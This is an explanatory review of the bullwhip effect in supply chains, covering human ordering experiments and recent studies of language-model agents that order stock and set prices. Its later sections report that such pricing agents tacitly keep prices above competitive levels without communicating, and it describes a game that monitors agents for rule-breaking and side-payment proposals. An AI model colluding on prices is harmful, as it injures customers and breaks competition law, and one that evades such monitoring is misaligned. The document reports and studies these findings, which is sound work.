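In a 2009 laboratory study, Elena Katok and Diana Wu tested revenue sharing with retailers who chose how much to stock before knowing demand, instead of setting a price. The problem is similar, because a retailer that pays a high wholesale price stocks too little for the good of the chain. Revenue sharing and a contract in which the supplier buys back unsold goods both improved the chain's results, but by less than theory predicts. The two contracts are mathematically equivalent but generally produced different results.

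Part of the explanation may be that people respond weakly to profit margins when they choose how much to stock. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each unit sells for $10. If a unit costs $2, the retailer should stock 80, because the last unit has a 20% chance of selling and so brings in $2 on average, which just covers its cost. If a unit costs $8, the best stock is 20. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) summarises an experiment by Schweitzer and Cachon in which people ordered too little of high-profit products and too much of low-profit ones. A contract that raises the best stock from 20 to 80 would therefore raise such retailers' orders by less than 60 units.

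How a contract is described matters too. Zhang and colleagues also summarise a 2008 experiment by Ho and Zhang on two-part tariffs, which presented the payment either as a fixed fee or as a quantity discount. The chain did better with the discount. Perfectly rational companies would earn the full profit under either description, so the people who saw a fixed fee must have fallen short of it. A likely reason is that a large upfront payment feels like a loss.

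### Four reasons why orders swing more than sales

In *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) start from a shop that simply replaces what it has sold, so its orders are exactly as variable as its sales. The shop does this under four conditions: it does not use past sales to forecast future ones, its supplier never runs out, placing an order has no fixed cost, and the wholesale price never changes. They prove that dropping any one of these conditions can make orders more variable than sales, even when every company acts rationally.

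**Forecasting.** A shop that takes a busy week as a sign of more to come orders enough to replace what it sold and also raise its stock, as in the beer example in the first section. If half of any rise in demand carries over to the next period, the researchers' formula puts the variance of orders (the square of their standard deviation) at 1.75 times that of sales when delivery is immediate, and 2.64 times when it takes two periods.

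**Batching.** Each order costs money to process and ship, so shops order in batches. Suppose 20 shops each sell an average of 10 crates a day, with a standard deviation of 3, and order once every five working days. Their supplier receives orders for an average of 200 crates a day. The standard deviation of the daily total is 13 if equal numbers of shops order on each day, 90 if each shop picks its day at random, and 400 if they all order on the same day. Ordering patterns close to the last case are common, and some manufacturers receive more than 70% of a month's orders in its last week.

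**Changing prices.** Shops stock up when a supplier offers a discount. In the researchers' example, a shop fills its stock to 100 units at the low price and orders nothing for the next three periods, although its customers keep buying.

**Shortages.** Buyers who expect a shortage order more than they need.

Lee and colleagues match these causes with remedies that some companies were already using in the 1990s:

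| Cause | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | Give suppliers the shop's sales data, let them manage its stock, deliver faster |
| Batching | Make ordering cheaper, allow mixed truckloads, spread deliveries over the month |
| Changing prices | Keep prices steady, or deliver a discounted purchase in instalments |
| Shortages | Allocate by past sales, reveal how much is available, limit changes to orders |

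### Ordering more than you need

Shortages turn ordering into a game between buyers, because each buyer's share depends on what the others order. Suppose two shops each need 100 printers. A shop loses $10 for each printer it lacks and $1 for each one it cannot sell. Half the time, the manufacturer can make only 100 printers in total and divides them in proportion to the orders. Otherwise it fills both orders in full.

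If both shops order 100, each gets 50 in a shortage. But a shop that orders 200 while the other orders 100 gets 67. At equilibrium, adding one more printer to an order must gain as much in a shortage as it loses otherwise. If both shops order z, one more printer on the order raises a shop's share by 100·z/(2z)², or 25/z printers. The condition is therefore

½ · 10 · 25/z = ½ · 1

which gives z = 250. The manufacturer receives orders for 500 printers when the shops need 200. In a shortage each shop still gets 50, so the inflated orders gain them nothing, and without a shortage each is left with 150 printers it cannot sell.

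If shops put the chance of a shortage below about 29%, each orders exactly 100 printers. At 50% each orders 250, and at 75% each orders 750. A rumour of a shortage can therefore multiply orders even when customers buy no more than usual. If the shops could return surplus printers for free, each could always gain by ordering more. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of identical shops facing uncertain demand, the possibility of rationing never lowers equilibrium orders and usually raises them.

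*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), an article for managers by the same researchers, describes how Hewlett-Packard rationed LaserJet III printers when it could not make enough of them. Orders surged, and the company could not tell how much of the increase was real demand. When it stopped rationing, many resellers cancelled their orders, and Hewlett-Packard lost millions of dollars on surplus stock and unnecessary capacity. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, cite two studies of orders in the semiconductor industry, both of which found that gaming caused inefficiency.

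A manufacturer can remove the reason to exaggerate orders by dividing scarce goods according to past sales, as General Motors did with its dealers. A shop's order then has no effect on its share, so both shops in the example order 100. But a shop that has recently gained customers gets too little. Revealing how much stock is available can prevent panic when there is no shortage, but the manufacturer still needs a way to divide the stock when there is one.

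Another remedy is to limit how far buyers can change their orders. Lee and colleagues describe a common contract in which a buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. Four weeks later, the buyer can change the forecast by up to 30%. Four weeks after that, it can change the revised figure by up to 15%, and the order is then fixed. A buyer that first forecasts 1,000 units can therefore order at most 1,495.

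Real buyers may inflate their orders less than theory predicts. In a 2012 study, Yefen Chen, Xuanming Su and Xiaobo Zhao had people play a rationing game with two retailers. The Nash equilibrium greatly overstated how much players inflated their orders, and a quantal response model, which allows for mistakes, fitted the orders better. Players came closer to perfect rationality as they repeated the game but did not necessarily reach it.

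The printer example suggests why shops have little incentive to order the equilibrium quantity. If the other shop orders 250, ordering 200 instead of 250 adds less than $3 to a shop's expected loss of $325. And if a shop is unsure whether the other will order more or less than 250, its best reply is to order less than 250.

### How much the swings grow

Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, calculate how much forecasting alone adds. Suppose a shop forecasts demand by averaging the last p periods and keeps enough stock, including goods on their way, to cover L periods, where L is the lead time between ordering and receiving goods. Each period, the newest sales figure enters the average and the oldest drops out. If the newest is one crate higher than the oldest, the forecast rises by 1/p and the stock target by L/p. The shop's order is therefore

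(1 + L/p) · newest sales − (L/p) · oldest sales

If demand in different periods is independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

A shop's orders vary more if it also adjusts its safety stock to recent forecasting errors, so the formula gives a lower bound. The calculation assumes that shops can return surplus stock for free, but the researchers' simulations suggest this makes little difference.

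With L = 2 and p = 5, variance grows by a factor of at least 2.12 at each company. If every company forecasts from the orders it receives, the factors multiply. If every company instead sees what the shop's customers buy, the formula applies only once, with the lead times of the companies so far added together:

| Companies passed | Without shared sales data | With shared sales data |
|---|---|---|
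| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 20.2 | 9.3 |

Shared data thus cuts the increase in variance from 20-fold to about 9-fold but does not prevent it, because every company still changes its stock target whenever the forecast moves. A smoother forecast helps more in this example. If companies averaged over 20 periods instead of 5, variance would grow only 2.2-fold over four companies even without shared data, but the companies would take longer to notice a real change in demand.

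### The Beer Game

The theory so far assumes that companies follow sensible ordering rules. The Beer Game tests what people do. Four players run a supply chain like the one in the first section, as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper that became a well-known journal article in 1989, describes the standard version. Each week, a player pays $0.50 for every case in stock and $1 for every case owed but not yet delivered. Orders and deliveries take time, players may not talk, and the team with the lowest total cost wins the money all the teams staked.

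Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, then eight a week for the rest of the game. Only the retailer sees this. Sterman analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and executives:

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak order (cases a week) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Variance of orders | 1.6 | 13 | 23 | 45 | 72 |

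Teams ran out of beer, ordered heavily, and then had far too much. Their average cost was $2,028, nearly ten times the $204 that a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have cost. These teams were probably better than average, because the analysis left out 37 games, mostly with bookkeeping errors, which were slightly more common in the most extreme games.

To find out what went wrong, Sterman fitted an ordering rule to each player:

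order = expected demand + α · (target − stock − β · goods on order)

with a minimum of zero. Stock is negative when a player owes beer. The number α is the share of any gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of goods already ordered that the player takes into account. The rule explained 71% of the variation in orders on average. The mean α was 0.26 and the mean β only 0.34, while the best results would have come from setting both to 1.

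Suppose a player is 20 cases below target, with 20 extra cases already on the way. A player who counted them all would order nothing extra. The average player counts only 6.8 of them, which leaves a shortfall of 13.2, and orders 0.26 of that, or about 3.4 more cases. If none arrive by the next week, the player orders still more.

One factory player closed 65% of the gap each week and ignored all goods on order. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 cases to 20, this player's rose from 4 to 50. The factory's stock later reached 69 cases, while the distributor's orders fell to about 5 a week. Another factory player closed 35% of the gap and counted all the goods on order. That player's orders rose by 85% as much as the distributor's, so the factory reduced the swing.

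Few players realised that they had caused the swings. When asked afterwards to draw customer demand, most drew a curve that rose steeply and then collapsed, and some refused to believe that demand had risen once and then stayed constant. Players who blame the customers will want a better forecast, but even a perfect one would not help them if they forget what they already have on order.

### Amplification without the four causes

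Lee and colleagues interpret the behaviour of Beer Game players more charitably. The players do not know what customers will buy, so they have good reason to raise their forecasts when orders suddenly rise. Undercounting plays a part, but some of the amplification could be rational.

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, separated the two explanations by removing all four causes from the game. Prices were constant, the factory had unlimited capacity, and orders had no fixed cost. The experimenters also wrote on a board, where all the players could see it, that customers were equally likely to buy any number of cases from 0 to 8 each week. The best policy was for players to pass on the orders they received, which would have kept the variance of orders at 5.33 all the way up the chain.

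The 11 teams of students still amplified orders. The variance of orders rose on 82% of the links between one player and the next, and all 44 players gave less weight to goods on order than to stock in hand. Selfishness cannot explain the result, because each player's bonus depended on the whole team's total cost.

In a second experiment, another 11 teams could see everyone's current stock and unfilled orders:

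| | Variance without stock data | Variance with stock data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 5.6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 8.5% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 51.5% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37.2% |

Even with the data, 42 of the 44 players still undercounted goods on order, and variance still rose on 69% of links. The data probably helped by letting distributors and factories see shortages developing further down the chain and prepare for the orders to come. The small improvements for retailers and wholesalers could be due to chance. This is a problem for data sharing in practice, because the shop has to provide the data while its suppliers get most of the benefit. Suppliers could pay for the data, perhaps through lower prices.

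Experience does not seem to remove the bias, though it may weaken its effects. Croson and Donohue also ran the first experiment with logistics managers and analysed four teams. Variance rose on 75% of links, but by less than among students, and 15 of the 16 managers undercounted goods on order. Many of them already knew the game, and nobody paid them for good results. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), which uses the game to test AI players, cites three studies in which managers and students performed comparably. Fu and Gonzalez found that playing the game repeatedly does help, but real managers rarely get to replay the same year.

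### Whether to believe a forecast

A supplier can check a buyer's stock levels but not its forecast, which the buyer may have reason to exaggerate. Suppose a manufacturer will need either 50 or 100 parts, and its supplier has to build capacity before finding out which. Spare capacity costs the manufacturer nothing, while a shortage loses it sales, so it would forecast 100 in either case. A supplier who understands this learns nothing from the forecast and ignores it, even when it is true.

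Özer and colleagues tested this situation in 2011, in another experiment that Zhang and colleagues summarise. Manufacturers' forecasts carried information about what they privately expected, and suppliers built more capacity when the forecast was higher. People were more honest and more trusting than the theory predicts. The forecasts could still have been inaccurate, since a manufacturer who adds 20% to every figure still reports more when it expects more.

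Several laboratories repeated this experiment, and the ones on two-part tariffs and shared stock data, for a 2023 replication project. Zhang and colleagues report that the project's results agreed with the original findings. Trust may still be fragile when much more money is at stake. The contract that limits changes to orders offers some protection, because a buyer who inflates the first forecast can reduce it only by a limited amount before having to pay for the goods.

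### How common the bullwhip effect is

Case studies give a poor idea of how common the effect is, because researchers tend to write about companies that have it. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, instead studied whole US industries, comparing the variance of the goods flowing into each industry with the variance of its sales. Wholesale industries amplified the variance, but retail industries generally did not, nor did most manufacturing industries.

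Seasons account for much of this. A toy factory that produces steadily all year for Christmas has smoother production than sales, which can hide amplification of less predictable changes. According to Bray and Mendelson, the industry study found amplification in 39 of 75 industries with seasonal variation included, and in 61 with it removed. Industry totals can also hide swings at individual companies, because one company's high orders can cancel out another's low ones.

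Bray and Mendelson studied 4,689 US public companies between 1974 and 2008. At about two thirds of them, orders varied more than sales. On average, this amplification was 15.8% of the variability of demand, but the median was only 6.7% and companies differed widely. The average was a third lower after 1994 than before. The study does not show why, though the decline is consistent with the spread of shared sales data and faster delivery.

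These increases are much smaller than those in the laboratory. If each of four companies in a row increased the variance by 15.8%, the total increase would be 80%, compared with nearly 11-fold in Croson and Donohue's first experiment. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because quarterly company accounts don't show swings that last only a few weeks. Companies also have software, experienced staff and customers they can telephone, none of which the Beer Game allows.

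Changes in demand that companies knew about more than nine months ahead accounted for 30% of the amplification, so panic does not explain all of it. Changes they learned of less than three months ahead accounted for 51%. A company can limit the short-notice swings by committing to its orders a few months in advance, but to limit those it knows about long beforehand, it needs to change its longer-term plans.

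## Supply chains run by AI agents

Players of the Beer Game order too much partly because they lose track of what they have already ordered. A program can avoid that mistake, and a language model could do the whole job because it can read a stock report and reply with a quantity. Long and colleagues tested this by having copies of one model play all four positions, from retailer to factory. Each copy was given its own stock, unfilled orders and latest incoming order, but nothing about the other three companies.

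### Language models in the Beer Game

The researchers compared the models with student teams at Georgia Tech who had played under the same conditions. The average total costs of a 20-week game were:

| Players | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 |
| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap and customer sales data | 652 |

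The last figure is 80% below the students' average. (This model appears as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but as Qwen2.5 3B in its results table.) Two other models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, broke the game's ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

The students' average is easy to beat because a few games with very high costs raise it sharply. The 11 teams' costs ranged from 696 to 8,785, with a median of 1,735, and the researchers left out a twelfth team whose costs reached 208,920. GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick beat the students' average but not their median, while the best Qwen setting's costs were 62% below the median.

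### Identical games with different results

Long and colleagues also ran a 25-week version 30 times with each model. Customers bought the same amounts every time, and the instructions never changed:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation (% of average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

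The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a company's orders vary from week to week. The researchers define a second kind, the agent bullwhip, based on how much a company's order in a given week varies across repeated runs. It occurs when that variance grows from one company to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same company.

If customer demand also differs between runs, the variance of an order has two parts:

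variance of order = variance of (average order for each demand pattern) + average of (variance of order for each demand pattern)

The variance in a model's orders has a demand part, which comes from changes in demand, and a decision part, which comes from the model ordering different amounts at the same level of demand. Suppose a model ordering for a wholesaler averages 10 cases when demand is low and 14 when it is high, and the two levels are equally likely. The demand part of the variance is then 4. If the model also orders 3 cases more or less than the average for that demand level, at random, the decision part is 9 and the total variance is 13. A perfect demand forecast could remove at most the demand part.

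To isolate the variation caused by the agents' decisions, the researchers had customers buy exactly four cases every week in every run. Orders still differed between runs. The differences were small at the retailer but increased further up the chain and over time.

A simplified model of the chain shows why small inconsistencies matter. If a company happens to aim one case too high this week, it orders one too many now and one too few next week. Random variation of σ² in its stock target therefore becomes 2σ² in its orders. The next company bases its forecast on those orders, which multiplies their variance by at least

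Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of expected demand it keeps in stock or on order, and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the newest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If every company's target has a variance of 1, the variance of orders is at least 2 at the retailer, 7 at the wholesaler, 21 at the distributor and 56 at the factory, even when customers never change what they buy.

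A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per order. Orders still varied widely between runs, and some were extreme. Using the median answer instead did no better.

A vote helps only when the model gives one answer clearly more often than the others. If a model would order 8 cases 51% of the time and 20 cases 49% of the time, a vote among 100 answers still produces an order of 20 in about 42% of weeks. The researchers attribute the failure to the models' poor ordering rules, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting goods already on their way, and a vote repeats these errors.

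### Budget caps, shared data and training

The simplest remedy was a budget that limited each agent's total spending. In the 20-week game, it cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen. It helped Qwen more in the 25-week game, lowering its average cost by 22% and its worst result by 45%. But the experimenters knew total customer demand in advance and set the budget at twice that amount. A real company would have to estimate demand, and too small a budget would block necessary orders.

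Sharing data helped when the researchers chose it carefully. Telling every agent what customers were buying that week cut costs by 7% for Qwen, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 25% for Llama 4 Maverick. Adding five weeks of sales history and an analysis of its volatility helped the older GPT-4o mini, but newer models did worse with these additions than with the current week's sales alone. Stock data, which steadied distributors and factories in Croson and Donohue's experiment with people, helped the agents little and often increased the swings.

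Instructions can also change the results. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, found that agents amplified orders most when told to be risk-averse and least when told to be risk-neutral. Long and colleagues reworded the agents' goal from minimising total costs to minimising a weighted average of storage and backlog costs. They call the effect on newer models negligible, but their table shows Qwen's costs rising by 70%.

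Training produced the largest improvement. It worked as follows:

1. A computer plays a batch of games with random customer demand, using one model for all four positions.
2. For each order, it adds up that position's costs from that week to the end of the game.
3. It compares the total with those for the same position and week in the other games.
4. It adjusts the model to make orders with below-average costs more likely.

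After training, the Qwen model's average result in the 25-week game fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst result fell from 2,847 to 1,353. With 30 runs before training and 30 after, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test used the standard Beer Game demand pattern, which was not among the random patterns used in training.

The researchers then trained a separate model for each position on that position's own costs. Extreme orders persisted, and the chain cost more than with no training. They take this as evidence that agents need feedback about the whole system. However, their best shared model had also learned from each position's own costs, not from the total. The shared model seems to have done better because it learned from all four positions, and it may also have had four times as many decisions to learn from.

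Either way, the result is hard to apply to real supply chains, because companies would have to pool cost data and train a common model. If they train separately, each agent's best policy keeps changing as the others learn, as it did for the vehicles that learned routes at the same time. A company that cannot persuade its suppliers to train together can still cap its own orders.

### Batches, rule-breaking and reruns

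*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) added rules that agents could try to break. Four companies sell to one another for 12 periods. A company cannot order more than one truckload of 60 units or spend more cash than it has, and the software blocks and records any attempt to break these limits. The agents can post public messages, but the rules forbid side payments and agreements that hurt customers. In half the games, a fire stops the supplier's production for three periods.

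Amar tested three small models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. The variance of orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times at the supplier, depending on the model and whether there was a fire. A standard formula that orders up to a target also amplified this variance, by 6 to 7 times at the retailer and 41 to 120 times at the supplier.

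Much of the agents' amplification came from batching their orders. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of decisions, although placing an order cost nothing extra. One Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Its average order was about 10 units, close to average customer demand, but its supplier saw demand stop and restart.

The agents rarely broke the rules. Out of 288 decisions per model, the software blocked one by DeepSeek, one by Luna and seven by GLM, nearly all because the company could not pay for the order. Amar searched the messages for keywords and found no proposals for side payments. Most messages shared stock levels, orders or forecasts. These results are mildly reassuring at best, because the agents were told in their instructions that the organiser recorded violations, the game had no way to transfer money, and a keyword search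 could miss a subtle proposal.

The most useful result came from playing the same games again. For Luna's games with the fire, the variance of orders divided by that of customer demand was:

| Demand sequence | Factory, first run | Factory, second run | Supplier, first run | Supplier, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 133 | 8 | 134 |
| 2 | 7 | 113 | 7 | 94 |
| 3 | 83 | 52 | 94 | 28 |

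The supplier's figure for the first sequence differed 17-fold between runs. Reusing a random seed keeps customers' purchases the same, but the model's answers can still vary, and the chain amplifies early differences. The fire seemed to make almost no difference to the factory's amplification in the first run, but seemed to multiply it by six in the second.

Three games per setting are therefore too few to show how a model responds to a disruption. The six factory figures in the table average 80, with a standard deviation of 45. An average of three such games has a standard error of about 26, and reducing it to 5 would take about 80 games. That would be affordable, since the whole pilot cost less than $1 in fees.

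Technical faults can also be mistaken for behaviour. In Amar's first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 requests failed, and the software recorded each failure as an order of zero and a rule violation. This inflated the order swings and the violation count until Amar separated failed requests from decisions.

### A warning that may be wrong

Language models can use written warnings, which standard ordering formulas cannot. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, tested whether models use them well. Their supply chain has four companies, including an importer that receives goods through a port. On day 11, all four learn that a typhoon has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. Any closure would last from day 17 to day 19. Orders take four days to arrive, so after the first warning,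 only orders that the importer places on day 11 or 12 can arrive before a closure.

The closure would cut off about 12 units, so a 50% chance of closure gives an expected shortage of 6. In simulations with a good ordering formula, the chain did best when the importer added half the expected shortage to its stock target, but this saved only about 6 on an average cost of roughly 650. When all four companies added the full expected shortage, costs rose by 63, because the retailer and wholesaler drew goods away from the importer just before it needed them.

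Joo and colleagues then let each of four models run the whole chain on ten sequences of customer demand:

| Chain run by | Cost in normal weather | Extra orders when the storm approaches (formula = 1) | Average cost added by the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, importer adds the full expected shortage | 593 | 1.0 | −2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 0.9 | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 1.8 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 3.3 | 62 |
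| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 2.4 | 169 |

The cost increases for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant, and both chains had higher costs with the warnings on all ten sequences. The other two increases could be chance. On average, the warnings did not lower costs for any model's chain, even when the port did close.

Sonnet ordered less extra stock than Opus during the warning but lost far more. Its wholesaler kept taking stock from the importer, whose backlog tripled when the storm came. Sonnet's agents gave goods on order at most 27% of the weight they gave stock in hand, below the 34% average for people in Sterman's experiment. For the other three models, the figure was 47% to 90%.

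In normal weather, all four models' orders varied less than customer demand at every position, so there was no bullwhip effect. The models were newer than those Long and colleagues tested, but the task was also easier because every agent knew the distribution of customer demand. All four models ran at low reasoning effort with one version of the instructions, so the ranking may not hold in other settings.

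### Models as stand-ins for people

Researchers could save money by testing supply-chain policies on language models instead of people. Zhang and colleagues gave 11 older models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and versions of Llama and Qwen, the same tasks as the participants in nine human experiments. Ten reproduced the finding that manufacturers' forecasts are informative and suppliers partly trust them. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the finding that sharing stock data reduces swings in orders in the Beer Game.

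Even when a model showed the same effect as people, its answers were less spread out than theirs and clustered around a few values. For Llama 70B, this difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of the mismatch in four experiments, including the Beer Game. The spread matters because rare, extreme orders cause much of the cost in a supply chain. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering moved its average closer to people's in some experiments and further away in others, but rarely corrected the spread.

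### How sellers keep prices high without agreeing to

Cooperation between a supplier and a retailer can lower prices for customers, as in the earlier example of two profit margins on one product. But when two sellers of the same product cooperate, they usually harm customers by keeping prices high instead of competing. Competition law forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, but they can also keep prices high without communicating.

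Suppose two shops each earn $100 a week at a high price and $60 at a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $150 a week until the other responds. If the other cuts its price the next week and keeps it low, undercutting gains $50 once and loses $40 every week after that. Undercutting is not worthwhile if the shop values a dollar next week at more than 56 cents today. If the other shop takes three weeks to notice, this threshold rises to 82 cents. High prices therefore last more easily when sellers are patient and can see each other's prices.

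In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs can learn by trial and error to collude on prices. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the long-run profit from each price. After long training, they responded to a price cut by lowering prices for several periods and then gradually raising them again. Critics doubted that this would happen in practice, because the training is slow and costly and competitors could exploit the programs.

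Language models can set prices above the competitive level without long training on the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pairs of agents in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. Profits came close to those of a monopoly when the instructions repeated that long-run profit was the goal. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions instead mentioned that a lower price could sell more.

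To find out why, the researchers stopped a simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars is at least part of the cause. A 2026 update found similar results with GPT-5.2.

### What makes high prices collapse

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that such results depend on the sellers being alike. Using the open model DeepSeek-R1, they measured how far prices rose above the competitive level:

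| Sellers | Price increase |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller version of the model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data between sellers weakened the effect but still left prices 7% to 10% too high. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues, by contrast, report that high prices still emerged when firms used different pricing agents.

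The newest evidence suggests the information agents receive matters more. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that saw a full history of both sellers' prices kept prices so high that buyers received only 15% of the total gain from trade. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results, and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, competed until buyers received 95%.

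To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market where the sellers' products differed. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the excess in prices. Asking for a set of probabilities instead of a single price made no difference. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size.

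The agents in Wang and colleagues' experiments could not see one another's decisions, which may explain why they moved towards competitive prices and quantities. Ten rounds may also have been too few for high prices to develop.

Hiding prices from an agent does not always keep prices competitive. In one run, an agent that could see its rival's prices kept its own price high, and another that could not see them learned from its sales that it could charge almost as much. Prices then rose and fell in cycles but stayed above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues ran each such mixed market only once, and Amar's reruns differed widely, so these runs cannot establish how often this happens.

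Of the 21 pairings of ordinary learning programs that did not include an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices, though some took millions of periods. A company could still profit by replacing such a program with a language model. Against four common learning programs, language-model agents that saw only their own results took 71% to 72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting opponents that were still experimenting. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that also learned from the rival's visible prices.

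### Use by companies, and the models not yet tested

Companies have started to use generative AI to set prices. Fish and colleagues give Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, as examples. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta uses it to set some of its domestic fares, and Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop in an experiment called Project Vend. Bichler and colleagues note that software vendors also offer agents that connect to a merchant's stock and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve.

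None of these examples shows that AI agents have colluded. The closest evidence is a 2024 study, cited by Keppo and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors used them. This fits the idea that sellers must respond to one another, but it does not show how language models would behave in the same markets.

The experiments with ordering agents all used simulated companies and did not include the strongest models now available. Long, Amar and Joo and their colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. These models might order better still, since supply chains run by newer models had far lower costs in Long and colleagues' comparison. But Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 made costly errors with the typhoon warning, so a company would need to test any successor over many runs, including false alarms, before letting it place orders.
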